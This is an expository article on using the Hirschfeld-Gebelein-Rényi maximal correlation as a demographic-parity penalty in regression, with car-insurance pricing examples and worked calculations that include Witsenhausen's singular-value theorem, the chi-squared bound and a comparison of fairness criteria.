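# Using the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation as a demographic-parity penalty for continuous predictions

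## Demographic parity when predictions and the protected attribute are continuous

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can reach. In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) proposed using it to train models whose outputs do not depend on a personal characteristic such as age. Most earlier work on fairness in machine learning compared two groups, such as men and women, and that comparison has no obvious counterpart when both the characteristic and the model's output are continuous.

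Regression predicts a number from a set of features. A car insurer uses it to estimate what a policy will cost. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) describes the pure premium as the loss the insurer expects over the period of cover, usually a year. The insurer has records of past policies, each with features X (the power of the car, the address, the driver's occupation) and a true cost Y, and it looks for a function of X whose prediction Ŷ is close to Y. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (Ŷ − Y)² over all policies. An error of 200 euros therefore counts four times as much as an error of 100. The function with the lowest possible MSE is E[Y | X], the average cost among policies with the same features.

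A protected attribute, S, is a characteristic on which the prediction should not depend. European Union rules have barred insurers from using gender to set premiums since December 2012, and the US states of Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups (Huang and Hooker, 2026, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*). Anti-discrimination law also covers age, which is a difficult case because it is continuous and helps to predict claims.

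Demographic parity is the requirement that Ŷ be statistically independent of S, so that the prediction has the same distribution at every value of S:

P(Ŷ ≤ y | S = s) = P(Ŷ ≤ y) for every y and every s.

Agarwal, Dudik and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, were among those who stated demographic parity for real-valued predictions. In car insurance, demographic parity with respect to age means that a driver's quote reveals nothing about the driver's age. If young drivers claim more than old ones, equal prices mean that older drivers pay more than they cost to insure and younger drivers pay less. Actuaries have nonetheless favoured demographic parity over the rival criteria, partly because the rivals involve conditioning on the true outcome or on the prediction, which is hard when both are continuous (*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, 2026).

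### From a gap between groups to a curve

With two groups, the standard measure is the gap between their average predictions, |E[Ŷ | S = 0] − E[Ŷ | S = 1]|. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, call this measure inapplicable to a continuous attribute because the data do not fall into distinct groups. Age, for example, does not divide people into natural groups whose average predictions could be compared. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) names age as an example of a protected attribute but still develops its theory for two groups, with an extension to several.

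The obvious repair is to cut age into bands. Suppose that drivers' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 80 and that a model charges a driver of age s

400 + 0.2 (s − 50)² euros.

Drivers aged 20 and 80 pay 580 euros, and drivers aged 50 pay 400. An auditor who splits the portfolio at 50 finds an average of 460 euros on both sides, so the measured gap is zero. With ten-year bands the auditor sees the pattern, with averages of about 527, 447 and 407 euros for drivers in their twenties, thirties and forties, but the average of 527 covers prices from 580 down to 480. Bands can also exaggerate differences at their edges. Drivers aged 29 and 31 pay 488 and 472 euros, a difference of 16, while the averages of their bands differ by 80.

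Mary and colleagues call such distortions threshold effects. Jiang and colleagues similarly object that a tiny change in the attribute can move a person into another group. In work on skin tone, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) add in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* that using predefined groups means assuming everyone inside a group fares alike, and that crude groups can lead an auditor to underestimate discrimination. Narrower bands help only up to a point. With one band per year of age, a portfolio of 1,000 drivers leaves about 17 in each, and the averages would differ by chance even if the model's predictions did not depend on age.

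Bands do have the advantage of showing which people lose out. Shilova and colleagues point out that HGR and similar measures give only a single figure for the whole population, whereas regulators often want to know who loses out. Their method keeps the bands but uses the data to set the boundaries, choosing the partition across which the measured disparity varies most.

The alternative to bands is to keep age continuous and look at the average prediction as a function of it. This function is the conditional mean profile,

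m(s) = E[Ŷ | S = s].

In the example, m(s) is the U-shaped price curve, since the price depends only on age. In a real portfolio, drivers of the same age receive many different quotes, and m(s) is their average. Mean demographic parity is the weaker requirement that m(s) be the same at every s. Several penalties are computed directly from m(s). For example, the generalised demographic parity score (GDP) of Jiang and colleagues is the average absolute distance between m(S) and the overall average prediction.

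### Equal averages are not independence

If half of all 20-year-olds get a quote of 260 euros and half get 660, while every 50-year-old gets 460, the average quote is 460 euros at both ages, but one can still infer a customer's age from the quote.

When a prediction can only be 0 or 1, groups with equal averages also have equal distributions, so the literature on yes-or-no decisions could treat equal averages and full independence as one requirement. For prices the two requirements differ, and researchers disagree about which to pursue. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, choose full independence because groups with identical averages can have different distributions. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, prefer equal averages when the concern is a systematic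 shift in the average. They argue that full independence also constrains the spread, tails and shape of the predictions, and can reduce accuracy even after the averages have become equal. They acknowledge that their own criterion leaves differences in variance and tails uncontrolled.

HGR is zero only when the two variables are fully independent. An insurer that cares only about average prices by age would therefore sacrifice accuracy to enforce a stronger condition than it wants.

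### Why deleting age does not remove age

Leaving age out of a model's inputs, the simplest way to stop the model from using it, rarely works because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Car insurance data contain many proxies for age. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes a French data set that includes two. One is the number of years a driver has held a licence, which sets a minimum for the driver's age. The other is the French bonus-malus coefficient, which starts at 1, falls by 5% for each year without an accident and reaches 0.5 after thirteen such years, so a driver at 0.5 is unlikely to be in their early twenties.

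The mechanism is easy to write down. A model without access to S learns, at best, E[Y | X], and its conditional mean profile is then

m(s) = E[ E[Y | X] | S = s ].

The curve is flat only if the cost-relevant mix of features is the same at every age. A flexible model makes this worse because it can combine several weak proxies for age into a good one. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes this as reconstructing the forbidden attribute from neutral features.

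In *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) simulate a household insurance policy whose true cost depends on the floor area and age of the building, not directly on the policyholder's age. Floor area, however, varies with the policyholder's age, peaking at 40 and declining on either side. By their formulas, the part of the expected cost that varies with the house is about four and a half times as large for a policyholder of 40 as for one of 30 or 50. An ordinary neural network that predicts this cost well will therefore produce prices that rise and fall with the policyholder's age.

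Whether that counts as discrimination depends on the definition. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, following earlier actuarial work, says that proxy discrimination arises when the attribute has its own effect on the expected cost and the other features are informative about the attribute. The simulated policy meets only the second condition. Demographic parity is stricter because it rules out any dependence of the price on age, even when that dependence comes entirely from a legitimate rating factor.

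Evidence from real markets concerns race and gender more than age, but the mechanism is the same. Huang and Hooker cite a 2021 finding of racial and gender bias in peer-to-peer lending algorithms that did not use either attribute as an input. In their analysis of quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, premiums were between 34 and 158 dollars a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. Because the data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers and rely on a proxy for race, Huang and Hooker present the figures to illustrate the method, not to judge any one company.

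### Pearson correlation and its blind spot

If deleting S is not enough, the modeller has to measure the dependence that remains and reduce it. The most familiar measure is the Pearson correlation. For two variables U and V with finite, non-zero variance it is

ρ(U, V) = (E[UV] − E[U] E[V]) / (σ_U σ_V),

where σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and independent variables always have a correlation of 0. The trouble is that dependent variables can have a correlation of 0 as well, because ρ registers only the straight-line part of a relationship.

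Let S be symmetric about zero and let Ŷ = S². The numerator of ρ is E[S³] − E[S] E[S²]. Both E[S] and E[S³] are zero because positive and negative values cancel by symmetry. The correlation is therefore zero even though S determines Ŷ completely.

The U-shaped car price is the same case, with age measured from 50. Its correlation with age is zero, although a 20-year-old pays 180 euros more than a 50-year-old. The household simulation also has this structure. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki chose the link between surface and age so that the two have a Pearson correlation of 0.00, and they estimated the HGR between the ordinary network's price and age at 0.62.

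Independence is the strongest of the three conditions, followed by equal averages and then zero correlation. Independence makes m(s) constant, and a constant m(s) makes the correlation zero because the covariance of Ŷ with S equals the covariance of m(S) with S. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model trained only to have zero correlation with age may still charge by age, as the U-shaped tariff does. Squaring the distance from 50 before computing the correlation would reveal this dependence, giving a correlation of 1. HGR generalises this approach by maximising the correlation over all transformations of both variables.

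### Error plus λ times dependence

A penalty puts the measure of dependence into the quantity that the model minimises during training. In place of the MSE alone, the modeller minimises

MSE(Ŷ, Y) + λ · D(Ŷ, S),

where D is a measure of dependence and λ, the penalty weight, is a number of zero or more that the modeller sets. At λ = 0 the model pursues accuracy alone. As λ grows, a reduction in dependence becomes worth a larger loss of accuracy. The number has no meaning by itself: an insurer that switched its records from euros to cents would multiply the MSE by 10,000, and the old λ would then have almost no effect.

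The household simulation shows how accuracy falls as the penalty weight λ rises. With λ = 0, the network had an MSE of 1,229 and an HGR with age of 0.62. At λ = 50, the HGR was 0.27 and the MSE was 1,476, a fifth higher. At λ = 125, the HGR was 0.05, the price was close to 226 euros at nearly every age, and the MSE was 1,938. Removing the first half of the dependence raised the MSE much less than removing the rest. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because surface drives the cost, and the penalty suppresses whatever part of its effect varies with age.

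Neural networks are usually trained on such a loss by gradient descent. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters moved slightly, moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Using every policy at every step would be slow, so each step uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. This works for the MSE because the average error in a random sample is a fair estimate of the average error overall. Dependence is harder to estimate from a sample because it is a property of the whole joint distribution of Ŷ and S. For example, a mini-batch of 200 drivers whose ages span sixty years has, on average, only three or four drivers for each year of age.

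Mary and colleagues predicted crime rates in American communities using linear models trained on all the data at once and deep networks trained on mini-batches of 200, with λ between 1/16 and 64. Their criterion was that predictions be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome, which is related to demographic parity. Their penalty worked smoothly with mini-batches, but mini-batches hurt a competing penalty.

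Computing D requires the value of S for every policy in the training data, but the model does not need S as an input. Lee and colleagues stress this separation, which matters wherever the law forbids using the attribute to set prices. The insurer needs its past policyholders' ages to train the model, but a new customer can get a quote without giving an age. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) studies this situation in theory, where the prediction is a function of X alone and must still be independent of S. An insurer that has never recorded the attribute cannot compute the penalty.

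Other methods change the data before training or adjust the predictions afterwards. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) transforms the data using HGR as a guide, *FairReweighing* (2025) reweights the training examples, and Shilova and colleagues adjust the predictions group by group. A penalty acts during training, so the modeller can choose any trade-off between accuracy and independence by changing λ, but must retrain the model for each new value.

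## Defining the maximal correlation and computing small cases by hand

Squaring the distance from age 50 worked for the U-shaped tariff only because the shape of the curve was already known. The maximal correlation needs no such foresight. Its definition is

HGR(Ŷ, S) = sup ρ(f(Ŷ), g(S)).

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that none of the correlations exceeds. It is taken over all functions f and g for which f(Ŷ) and g(S) have finite, non-zero variance.

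Adding a constant to a variable or multiplying it by a positive number leaves its Pearson correlations unchanged. Nothing is lost, therefore, by considering only functions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation is then simply an average product:

HGR(Ŷ, S) = sup E[f(Ŷ) g(S)], with E[f(Ŷ)] = E[g(S)] = 0 and E[f(Ŷ)²] = E[g(S)²] = 1.

If Ŷ or S is constant, no such functions exist. In *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013), Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues set HGR to 0 in that case, so a model that quotes everyone the same price has an HGR of 0 with age.

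The coefficient is named after three people who worked on it between the 1930s and the 1950s. *The Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2014) credits Hermann Hirschfeld with the version for discrete variables, published in 1935, and Hans Gebelein with the version for continuous ones, published in 1941. According to *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (Huang, Makur and colleagues, 2024), Gebelein worked independently of Hirschfeld, and Alfréd Rényi built on Gebelein's work. Statisticians later reinvented the same analysis as correspondence analysis. In 2019, Mary and colleagues proposed their penalty for continuous attributes, and *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues) applied HGR to classification and clustering with discrete attributes.

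### Properties

Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, listed seven conditions that a measure of dependence ought to meet:

- It exists for every pair of non-constant variables.
- It is symmetric in the two variables.
- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 if and only if the variables are independent.
- It is 1 whenever one variable is a function of the other.
- It does not change under one-to-one transformations of either variable.
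- It equals the absolute Pearson correlation when the two variables are jointly normal.

HGR meets all seven. The absolute Pearson correlation fails four of them: the first, the fourth, the fifth and the sixth.

The fourth condition is the one that makes HGR suitable for demographic parity, and Rényi's proof needs only very simple transformations. Let f(Ŷ) be 1 when the price is below some threshold a and 0 otherwise, and let g(S) be 1 when age is below some threshold b and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two is

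P(Ŷ < a, S < b) − P(Ŷ < a) P(S < b).

If HGR is 0, this difference is 0 for every a and b, which is the definition of independence. Conversely, functions of independent variables are independent, so all their correlations are 0.

Invariance follows from the definition. Any function of the price is also a function of the logarithm of the price, and vice versa, so an insurer that models log-prices faces the same set of candidate transformations and gets the same HGR. A transformation that discards information, such as rounding quotes to the nearest ten euros, leaves a smaller set, so HGR can fall but cannot rise. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy*, derive a more general inequality. If Z depends on S only through Ŷ, then

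HGR(Z, S) ≤ HGR(Z, Ŷ) · HGR(Ŷ, S).

The same inequality applies to a model that does not use age as an input. Its prices depend on age only through the features X, so their HGR with age cannot exceed the HGR between X and age.

An HGR of 1 is harder to interpret than an HGR of 0. Rényi pointed out that HGR is 1 whenever some non-constant function of one variable equals some function of the other. If the quote in whole euros were odd for drivers of odd age and even for drivers of even age, HGR would be 1 even if the quote gave no other information about age.

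Huang and colleagues give a more troubling example. Suppose that one driver in a thousand belongs to a group with an age and a price that nobody else has, and that price and age are independent among the other 999. A function that is 1 for this group and 0 for everyone else can be computed from price alone or from age alone, so the two versions correlate perfectly and HGR is 1. It would still be 1 if the group were one driver in a million, but 0 if the group did not exist. Móri and Székely proved in *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* that such jumps are unavoidable, because no measure that is unchanged by all one-to-one transformations can vary continuously with the distribution. A handful of unusual customers can therefore, in principle, produce a very high value when the penalty is estimated from data.

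### The best transformation of one variable, given the other

Searching over two functions at once looks hopeless, but the problem becomes easy when one of them is fixed. Take any g with mean 0 and variance 1, and let h(y) be the average of g(S) among people whose prediction is y:

h(y) = E[g(S) | Ŷ = y].

Since f(Ŷ) is constant among people with the same prediction, averaging first within each prediction and then across predictions gives

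E[f(Ŷ) g(S)] = E[f(Ŷ) h(Ŷ)].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average product of two variables is at most the square root of the product of their mean squares. The mean square of f(Ŷ) is 1, so the right-hand side is at most √E[h(Ŷ)²]. It reaches that limit when f is a positive multiple of h. The best f is therefore the conditional expectation of g, divided by its standard deviation so that its variance is 1:

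f(y) = h(y) / √Var(h(Ŷ)).

The correlation it reaches is √Var(h(Ŷ)). The search over f has now disappeared, and what remains is a formula with one function, which Rényi also derived:

HGR² = sup Var(E[g(S) | Ŷ]), over all g with mean 0 and variance 1.

The roles of the two variables can be exchanged, so the best g for a fixed f is the rescaled average of f(Ŷ) at each age. This suggests a procedure: start with some g, compute the best f, compute the best g for that f, and continue. No step can lower the correlation, because each one picks the best function available. Breiman and Friedman introduced this method in 1985 as the alternating conditional expectations algorithm. If the optimal pair f\* and g\* exists, the procedure leaves it unchanged, and the pair satisfies

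E[g\*(S) | Ŷ] = HGR · f\*(Ŷ) and E[f\*(Ŷ) | S] = HGR · g\*(S).

An example from Huang and colleagues, with numbers filled in, illustrates the procedure. Three age groups are equally common, and the chance of each price level depends on the group as follows.

| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle-aged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Old | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

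Before standardising, the first g is 1 for the young and 0 for the other two groups. The best f for this g has a correlation of 0.721 with it. The best new g for that f raises the correlation to 0.777, and the next two steps raise it to 0.794 and 0.798. The limit is 0.8, where both functions are proportional to 1, 0 and −1 across their three categories, so the procedure ends up scoring the groups and the price levels in order and at even intervals.

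The starting function matters. In the U-shaped tariff of the previous section, drivers who pay a given price are equally likely to be the same number of years below or above 50, so their average age is always 50. If g starts as age itself, h is 0 at every price and the procedure stops immediately at a correlation of 0, although the true HGR is 1. Almost any other starting function avoids this problem.

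The paired equations also make it possible to check a continuous case by hand. Let the pair (S, Ŷ), suitably centred and scaled, be spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. At every s the prediction lies evenly between −√(1 − s²) and √(1 − s²), so its average is always 0. Mean demographic parity holds exactly, and the Pearson correlation is 0. The spread of the predictions, however, is widest at s = 0 and shrinks to nothing at the edges. The average of Ŷ² at a given s is (1 − s²)/3, and both squares have an overall mean of 1/4, so

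E[Ŷ² − 1/4 | S = s] = (1 − s²)/3 − 1/4 = −(1/3)(s² − 1/4).

Squaring both variables thus gives a correlation of −1/3, and reversing the sign of one of the squares gives 1/3. Rényi cites a proof by P. Bártfai that no other pair of transformations gives a higher correlation, so HGR is 1/3.

Dependence can be even stronger than this while the average stays flat. Asoodeh and colleagues construct two variables that share a random absolute value but have independent random signs. If the absolute value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the average of each variable given the other is always 0, but their squares are identical, so HGR is 1.

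### Witsenhausen's theorem for discrete variables

When both variables take a limited number of values, a theorem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1975 replaces the search over functions with a standard matrix calculation. Form a matrix Q with one row for each value of the prediction and one column for each value of the attribute, and the entries

Q(y, s) = P(y, s) / √(P(y) P(s)).

HGR is the second largest singular value of Q.

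Multiplying a vector by a matrix can change the vector's length, and singular values describe by how much. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix multiplies any vector's length. The second largest is the greatest factor among vectors at right angles to the one stretched most, and so on. Two vectors are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to 0.

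To see why these numbers have anything to do with correlation, weight each function by the square root of the probabilities, so that a(y) = f(y)√P(y) and b(s) = g(s)√P(s). Then

E[f(Ŷ) g(S)] = Σ a(y) Q(y, s) b(s),

where the sum covers all pairs of values. The requirement that g have a mean square of 1 becomes the requirement that b have length 1. The requirement that g have mean 0 becomes the requirement that b be at right angles to the vector with entries √P(s). The same holds for f and a. Multiplying b by Q amounts to taking the conditional average of g at each value of the prediction.

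The largest singular value is always 1. Averaging within groups cannot increase a variable's mean square, so Q cannot lengthen any vector. Averaging also leaves a constant function unchanged. In the weighted form, this means Q maps the vector with entries √P(s), which represents the constant function 1, to the vector with entries √P(y), and both have length 1. This holds whether or not the variables are dependent. The mean-zero condition in the definition of HGR excludes this vector, so HGR is the second singular value.

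The theorem also explains the alternating procedure. According to *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (2019), alternating conditional expectations are the same computation as power iteration, which finds singular values by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Starting with a function of mean 0 keeps the iteration from settling on the useless constant function (*An Information-theoretic Approach to Unsupervised Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Data*, 2019). The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the third singular value to the second (*Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, 2026). In the example with three age groups and three price levels, the singular values are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so the ratio is one half, and the distance from 0.8 shrinks to roughly a quarter of its previous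 size at each step.

If two groups are equally common, and 30% of one and 70% of the other receive a high price, the singular values in the theorem are 1 and 0.4. HGR is the second value, 0.4, which equals the gap between the two rates.

### Three age groups and two price levels

Let S take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the prediction be either high or low. The probability of a high prediction is 0.2 when S = −1, 0.8 when S = 0, and 0.2 when S = 1. Overall, 40% of predictions are high. The joint probabilities are:

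| | S = −1 | S = 0 | S = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 6/15 |
| Low | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 9/15 |

If we code a high prediction as 1 and a low one as 0, the average of Ŷ·S is −1/15 + 0 + 1/15 = 0. The average of S is also 0, so the Pearson correlation is 0. But someone in the middle group is four times as likely to receive a high prediction as someone in either of the other groups.

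For Witsenhausen's matrix, divide each joint probability by the square root of the product of its row total and its column total. The top left entry, for example, is (1/15) / √(6/15 × 1/3) = 0.183. The whole matrix is:

| Q | S = −1 | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.183 | 0.730 | 0.183 |
| Low | 0.596 | 0.149 | 0.596 |

A matrix with two rows has at most two non-zero singular values, and the first is known to be 1. The second follows from a general fact: the squares of a matrix's entries add up to the sum of its squared singular values. (Both equal the sum of the diagonal entries of Q multiplied by its own transpose.) The squared entries add up to 0.600 in the top row and 0.733 in the bottom row, or 4/3 in total. Hence

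1 + HGR² = 4/3, so HGR² = 1/3 and HGR = 0.577.

The conditional-expectation formula gives the same answer without a matrix. Since the prediction has only two values, its standardised form is the only possible f, apart from sign. The variance of the prediction is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Its averages in the three groups are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, which deviate from the overall mean of 0.4 by −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. The variance of those averages is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.08, so the squared maximal correlation is 0.08/0.24 = 1/3. Dividing the deviations by their standard deviation gives the best g, with values −0.707, 1.414 and −0.707. This g takes one value on the middle group and another on both outer groups, which no linear function of S can do.

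Baharlouei and colleagues prove a formula for binary variables that makes the number 1/3 easier to interpret. When one variable is binary, with probability p of being 1,

HGR² = 1 − γ / (p(1 − p)),

where γ is the smallest mean squared error with which one can forecast the binary variable from the other. Here the best forecast of the prediction from S is 0.2, 0.8 or 0.2, with an error of 0.16 in each group, and 1 − 0.16/0.24 is again 1/3. Knowing a person's group removes a third of the variance of the prediction.

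### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence measures the distance between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold under independence:

χ² = Σ (P(y, s) − P(y)P(s))² / (P(y)P(s)).

Multiplying out the square gives three sums. The first is the sum of P(y, s)² / (P(y)P(s)), which is the sum of the squared entries of Q. The second is −2 times the sum of all joint probabilities, or −2, and the third is the sum of all products P(y)P(s), or 1. So χ² is the sum of the squared entries of Q, minus 1. By the fact used above, the sum of the squared entries is also the sum of the squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², σ₃² and so on, and σ₁ = 1. Therefore

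χ² = σ₂² + σ₃² + … ≥ σ₂² = HGR².

If either variable is binary, Q has only two rows or two columns, so it has no third singular value and χ² equals HGR². In the example with two price levels, both are 1/3. In the example with three price levels, χ² is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, while HGR² is 0.64.

The difference between the two measures is easiest to see in an expansion of the joint distribution that goes back to Hirschfeld:

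P(y, s) = P(y) P(s) [1 + σ₂ f₂(y) g₂(s) + σ₃ f₃(y) g₃(s) + …].

The 1 stands for independence, and each further term adds a pattern of dependence with its own pair of transformations. HGR is the strength of the strongest pattern, and χ² is the sum of the squared strengths of all the patterns. Each measure is 0 only when every pattern has strength 0, so they give the same condition for demographic parity but measure a model's distance from it differently.

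Opinions differ on whether measuring only the strongest pattern is enough. Huang and colleagues consider sums over several singular values generally more useful as measures of dependence. In the odd-and-even tariff, for example, 60 equally common ages and 60 equally common prices match only in being odd or even, yet HGR is at its maximum of 1, whereas χ² is 1 out of a possible 59. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020) make a similar objection to Baharlouei and colleagues' fairness penalty, which covers only the first pattern. In *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, they penalise several patterns at once.

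*Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (2014) states that if the variable with fewer values has k of them, χ² is at most (k − 1) times HGR². χ² reaches this bound when price and age determine each other completely, because every singular value is then 1. With ten age groups, χ² can be nine times HGR².

For continuous variables the sums become integrals and k has no limit. The inequality HGR² ≤ χ² still holds, and Rényi proved it directly. Let k(y, s) now denote the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginal densities, which is 1 everywhere under independence. For any standardised f and g, the correlation is the average of f(y) g(s) (k(y, s) − 1) over independent draws of y and s, since the −1 term averages to 0. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of the average of (k(y, s) − 1)², which is √χ².

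Rényi also showed that a finite χ² guarantees that a best pair of transformations exists. Without that condition, the supremum may not be attained. In his example, the points (S, Ŷ) fill a region that narrows to a tip at the origin. Functions that single out smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the tip have correlations ever closer to 1, but no pair of functions attains 1. The expansion into separate patterns needs the same condition, as Drach, Berg and colleagues (2026) note in *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints*. A best pair can still exist without finite χ². If Ŷ = S and both are continuous, f(y) = y and g(s) = s attain the maximum, although the joint distribution has no density and Rényi's formula for χ² does not apply.

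### Jointly Gaussian variables

Two variables are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Suppose that Ŷ and S are of this kind, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their Pearson correlation is r. All the singular values can then be worked out. The average of Ŷ at a given s is r·s, so the identity function shrinks by a factor of |r|. The next pattern uses squares. Given s, the prediction has mean r·s and variance 1 − r², so

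E[Ŷ² − 1 | S = s] = r²s² + (1 − r²) − 1 = r²(s² − 1).

The squared function shrinks by r², a suitable cubic function by |r|³, and so on for every higher power. The singular values after the first are therefore |r|, r², |r|³, .... The largest of these is |r|, so HGR = |r|, as Gebelein had already proved. Transforming the variables cannot increase the absolute correlation in this case, and a modeller who knew that prices and ages were jointly Gaussian could use the Pearson correlation instead.

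The chi-squared divergence adds up the squares of the whole series:

χ² = r² + r⁴ + r⁶ + … = r² / (1 − r²).

| r | HGR² | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 4.263 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 49.251 |

The two measures are almost identical when dependence is weak, because the higher powers of r are negligible. As r approaches 1, χ² grows without limit, while HGR² never exceeds 1. At r = 0.9, χ² is already 4.26 and HGR² is 0.81. A penalty weight λ chosen for one measure would therefore have a very different effect on the other, especially early in training, when a model's predictions may still depend heavily on age.

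## Deciding what must be independent of the attribute

HGR measures the dependence between any two variables, so a modeller has to choose which variable to pair with S. For demographic parity it is the prediction Ŷ, for equalised residuals it is the error Ŷ − Y, and for equalised odds it is the prediction among people with the same outcome Y. Grari and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on regression with continuous protected attributes, use the same loss and networks to train for demographic parity or equalised residuals, and change only the variable in the HGR estimate.

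The choice matters when outcomes differ by age, as they do in car insurance, where young drivers claim more. Suppose that a fifth of an insurer's customers are young, that every claim costs 3,000 euros, and that the yearly chance of a claim is 20% for a young driver and 10% for an older one. Their expected costs are 600 and 300 euros, and the average over the portfolio is 360. (Two age groups keep the arithmetic short.)

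### What each target does to prices

If quotes could vary only with age, demographic parity would require charging everyone 360 euros. Older drivers would pay 60 euros more than they cost to insure, and young drivers 240 euros less.

The equalised residuals criterion permits the difference in price. An insurer that charges 600 and 300 euros has an average error of zero at both ages, and Grari and colleagues explain the criterion as requiring that the overall error not deviate too much at any age. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires the whole distribution of errors to be the same at every age. The insurer's prices meet this definition if a driver's cost is the average for the age plus noise that does not depend on age.

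In the insurance example, penalising HGR(Ŷ − Y, S) would favour a uniform price over the accurate one. With accurate prices, the errors on young drivers are 600 euros without a claim and −2,400 with one, and the errors on older drivers are 300 and −2,700. These four values are all different, so the error determines the driver's age group and the HGR is 1. If everyone paid 360, the errors would be 360 or −2,640 at both ages, only their frequencies would differ, and the HGR would be 0.12. Real claims vary in size, which weakens the effect, but most policies have no claim in a given year, and for those the error is the price. An insurer that only wants to avoid systematic overcharging at some ages would do better to penalise the average error at each age.

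### Equalised odds and the largest conditional HGR

Equalised odds, also known as separation, requires that

P(Ŷ ≤ q | S = s, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ q | Y = y) for every q, s and y.

Quotes must have the same distribution at every age among drivers who made no claim, and also among drivers who made one. Charging young drivers 600 euros and older drivers 300 fails this test, because a young driver without a claim pays twice as much as an older driver without one. A perfect forecast passes because it depends only on the outcome.

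Grari and colleagues, in their 2022 work on motor pricing, say that equalised odds preserves the link between predictions and true claim costs. How much of the age gap in quotes remains depends on how well the model predicts claims, because under equalised odds age can affect the average quote only through the chance of a claim. If drivers who go on to claim are quoted d euros more on average than other drivers, the gap between the two age groups, whose claim rates are 0.20 and 0.10, is (0.20 − 0.10) × d. With a perfect forecast, d is 3,000 and the gap is the full 300 euros, but with a more realistic d of 70 it is 7 euros.

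| | Young drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 600 | 300 |
| Average price, demographic parity | 360 | 360 |
| Average price, zero average error at each age | 600 | 300 |
| Average price, equalised odds with d = 70 | 366 | 359 |

For an outcome as unpredictable as a car crash, then, equalised odds comes close to demographic parity.

To measure violations, Mary and colleagues compute HGR separately for each outcome and take the largest value:

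max over y of HGR(Ŷ, S | Y = y) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance that the modeller chooses. The same number comes out of a single definition of conditional HGR in which f and g may change with y, provided that they have mean 0 at every y and variance 1 overall. The overall correlation is then a weighted combination of the correlations at the separate outcomes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and functions that are zero everywhere except at the worst outcome attain it.

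Since a maximum is awkward to train against, Mary and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They compute the χ² divergence between Ŷ and S at each outcome and multiply the sum by λ. The sum no longer isolates the worst outcome, although χ² is at least as large as HGR² at each one.

To predict claim counts, Grari and colleagues group policies by number of claims and apply a separate HGR penalty, with its own λ, to each group. In one of their French data sets, 87.7% of policies had no claim, 10.4% had one and 1.9% had two or more. A demographic-parity penalty reduced disparities mainly in the claim-free group, while separate penalties brought them close to zero in all three groups. Their summary score averages HGR over the groups with equal weight, so the group with 1.9% of policies counts as much as the group with 87.7%.

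### The case for demographic parity

Equalised residuals and equalised odds both take the recorded outcome as the standard. Suppose that managers have for years marked older employees down by half a point in performance reviews, and that a model predicts those reviews perfectly. Its errors are all zero, so it satisfies both criteria, but it also reproduces the half-point reduction. Demographic parity does not refer to Y, and enforcing it would remove that reduction. *FairReweighing*, which targets separation, states that it assumes the recorded outcomes are fair and that domain experts must judge whether they are.

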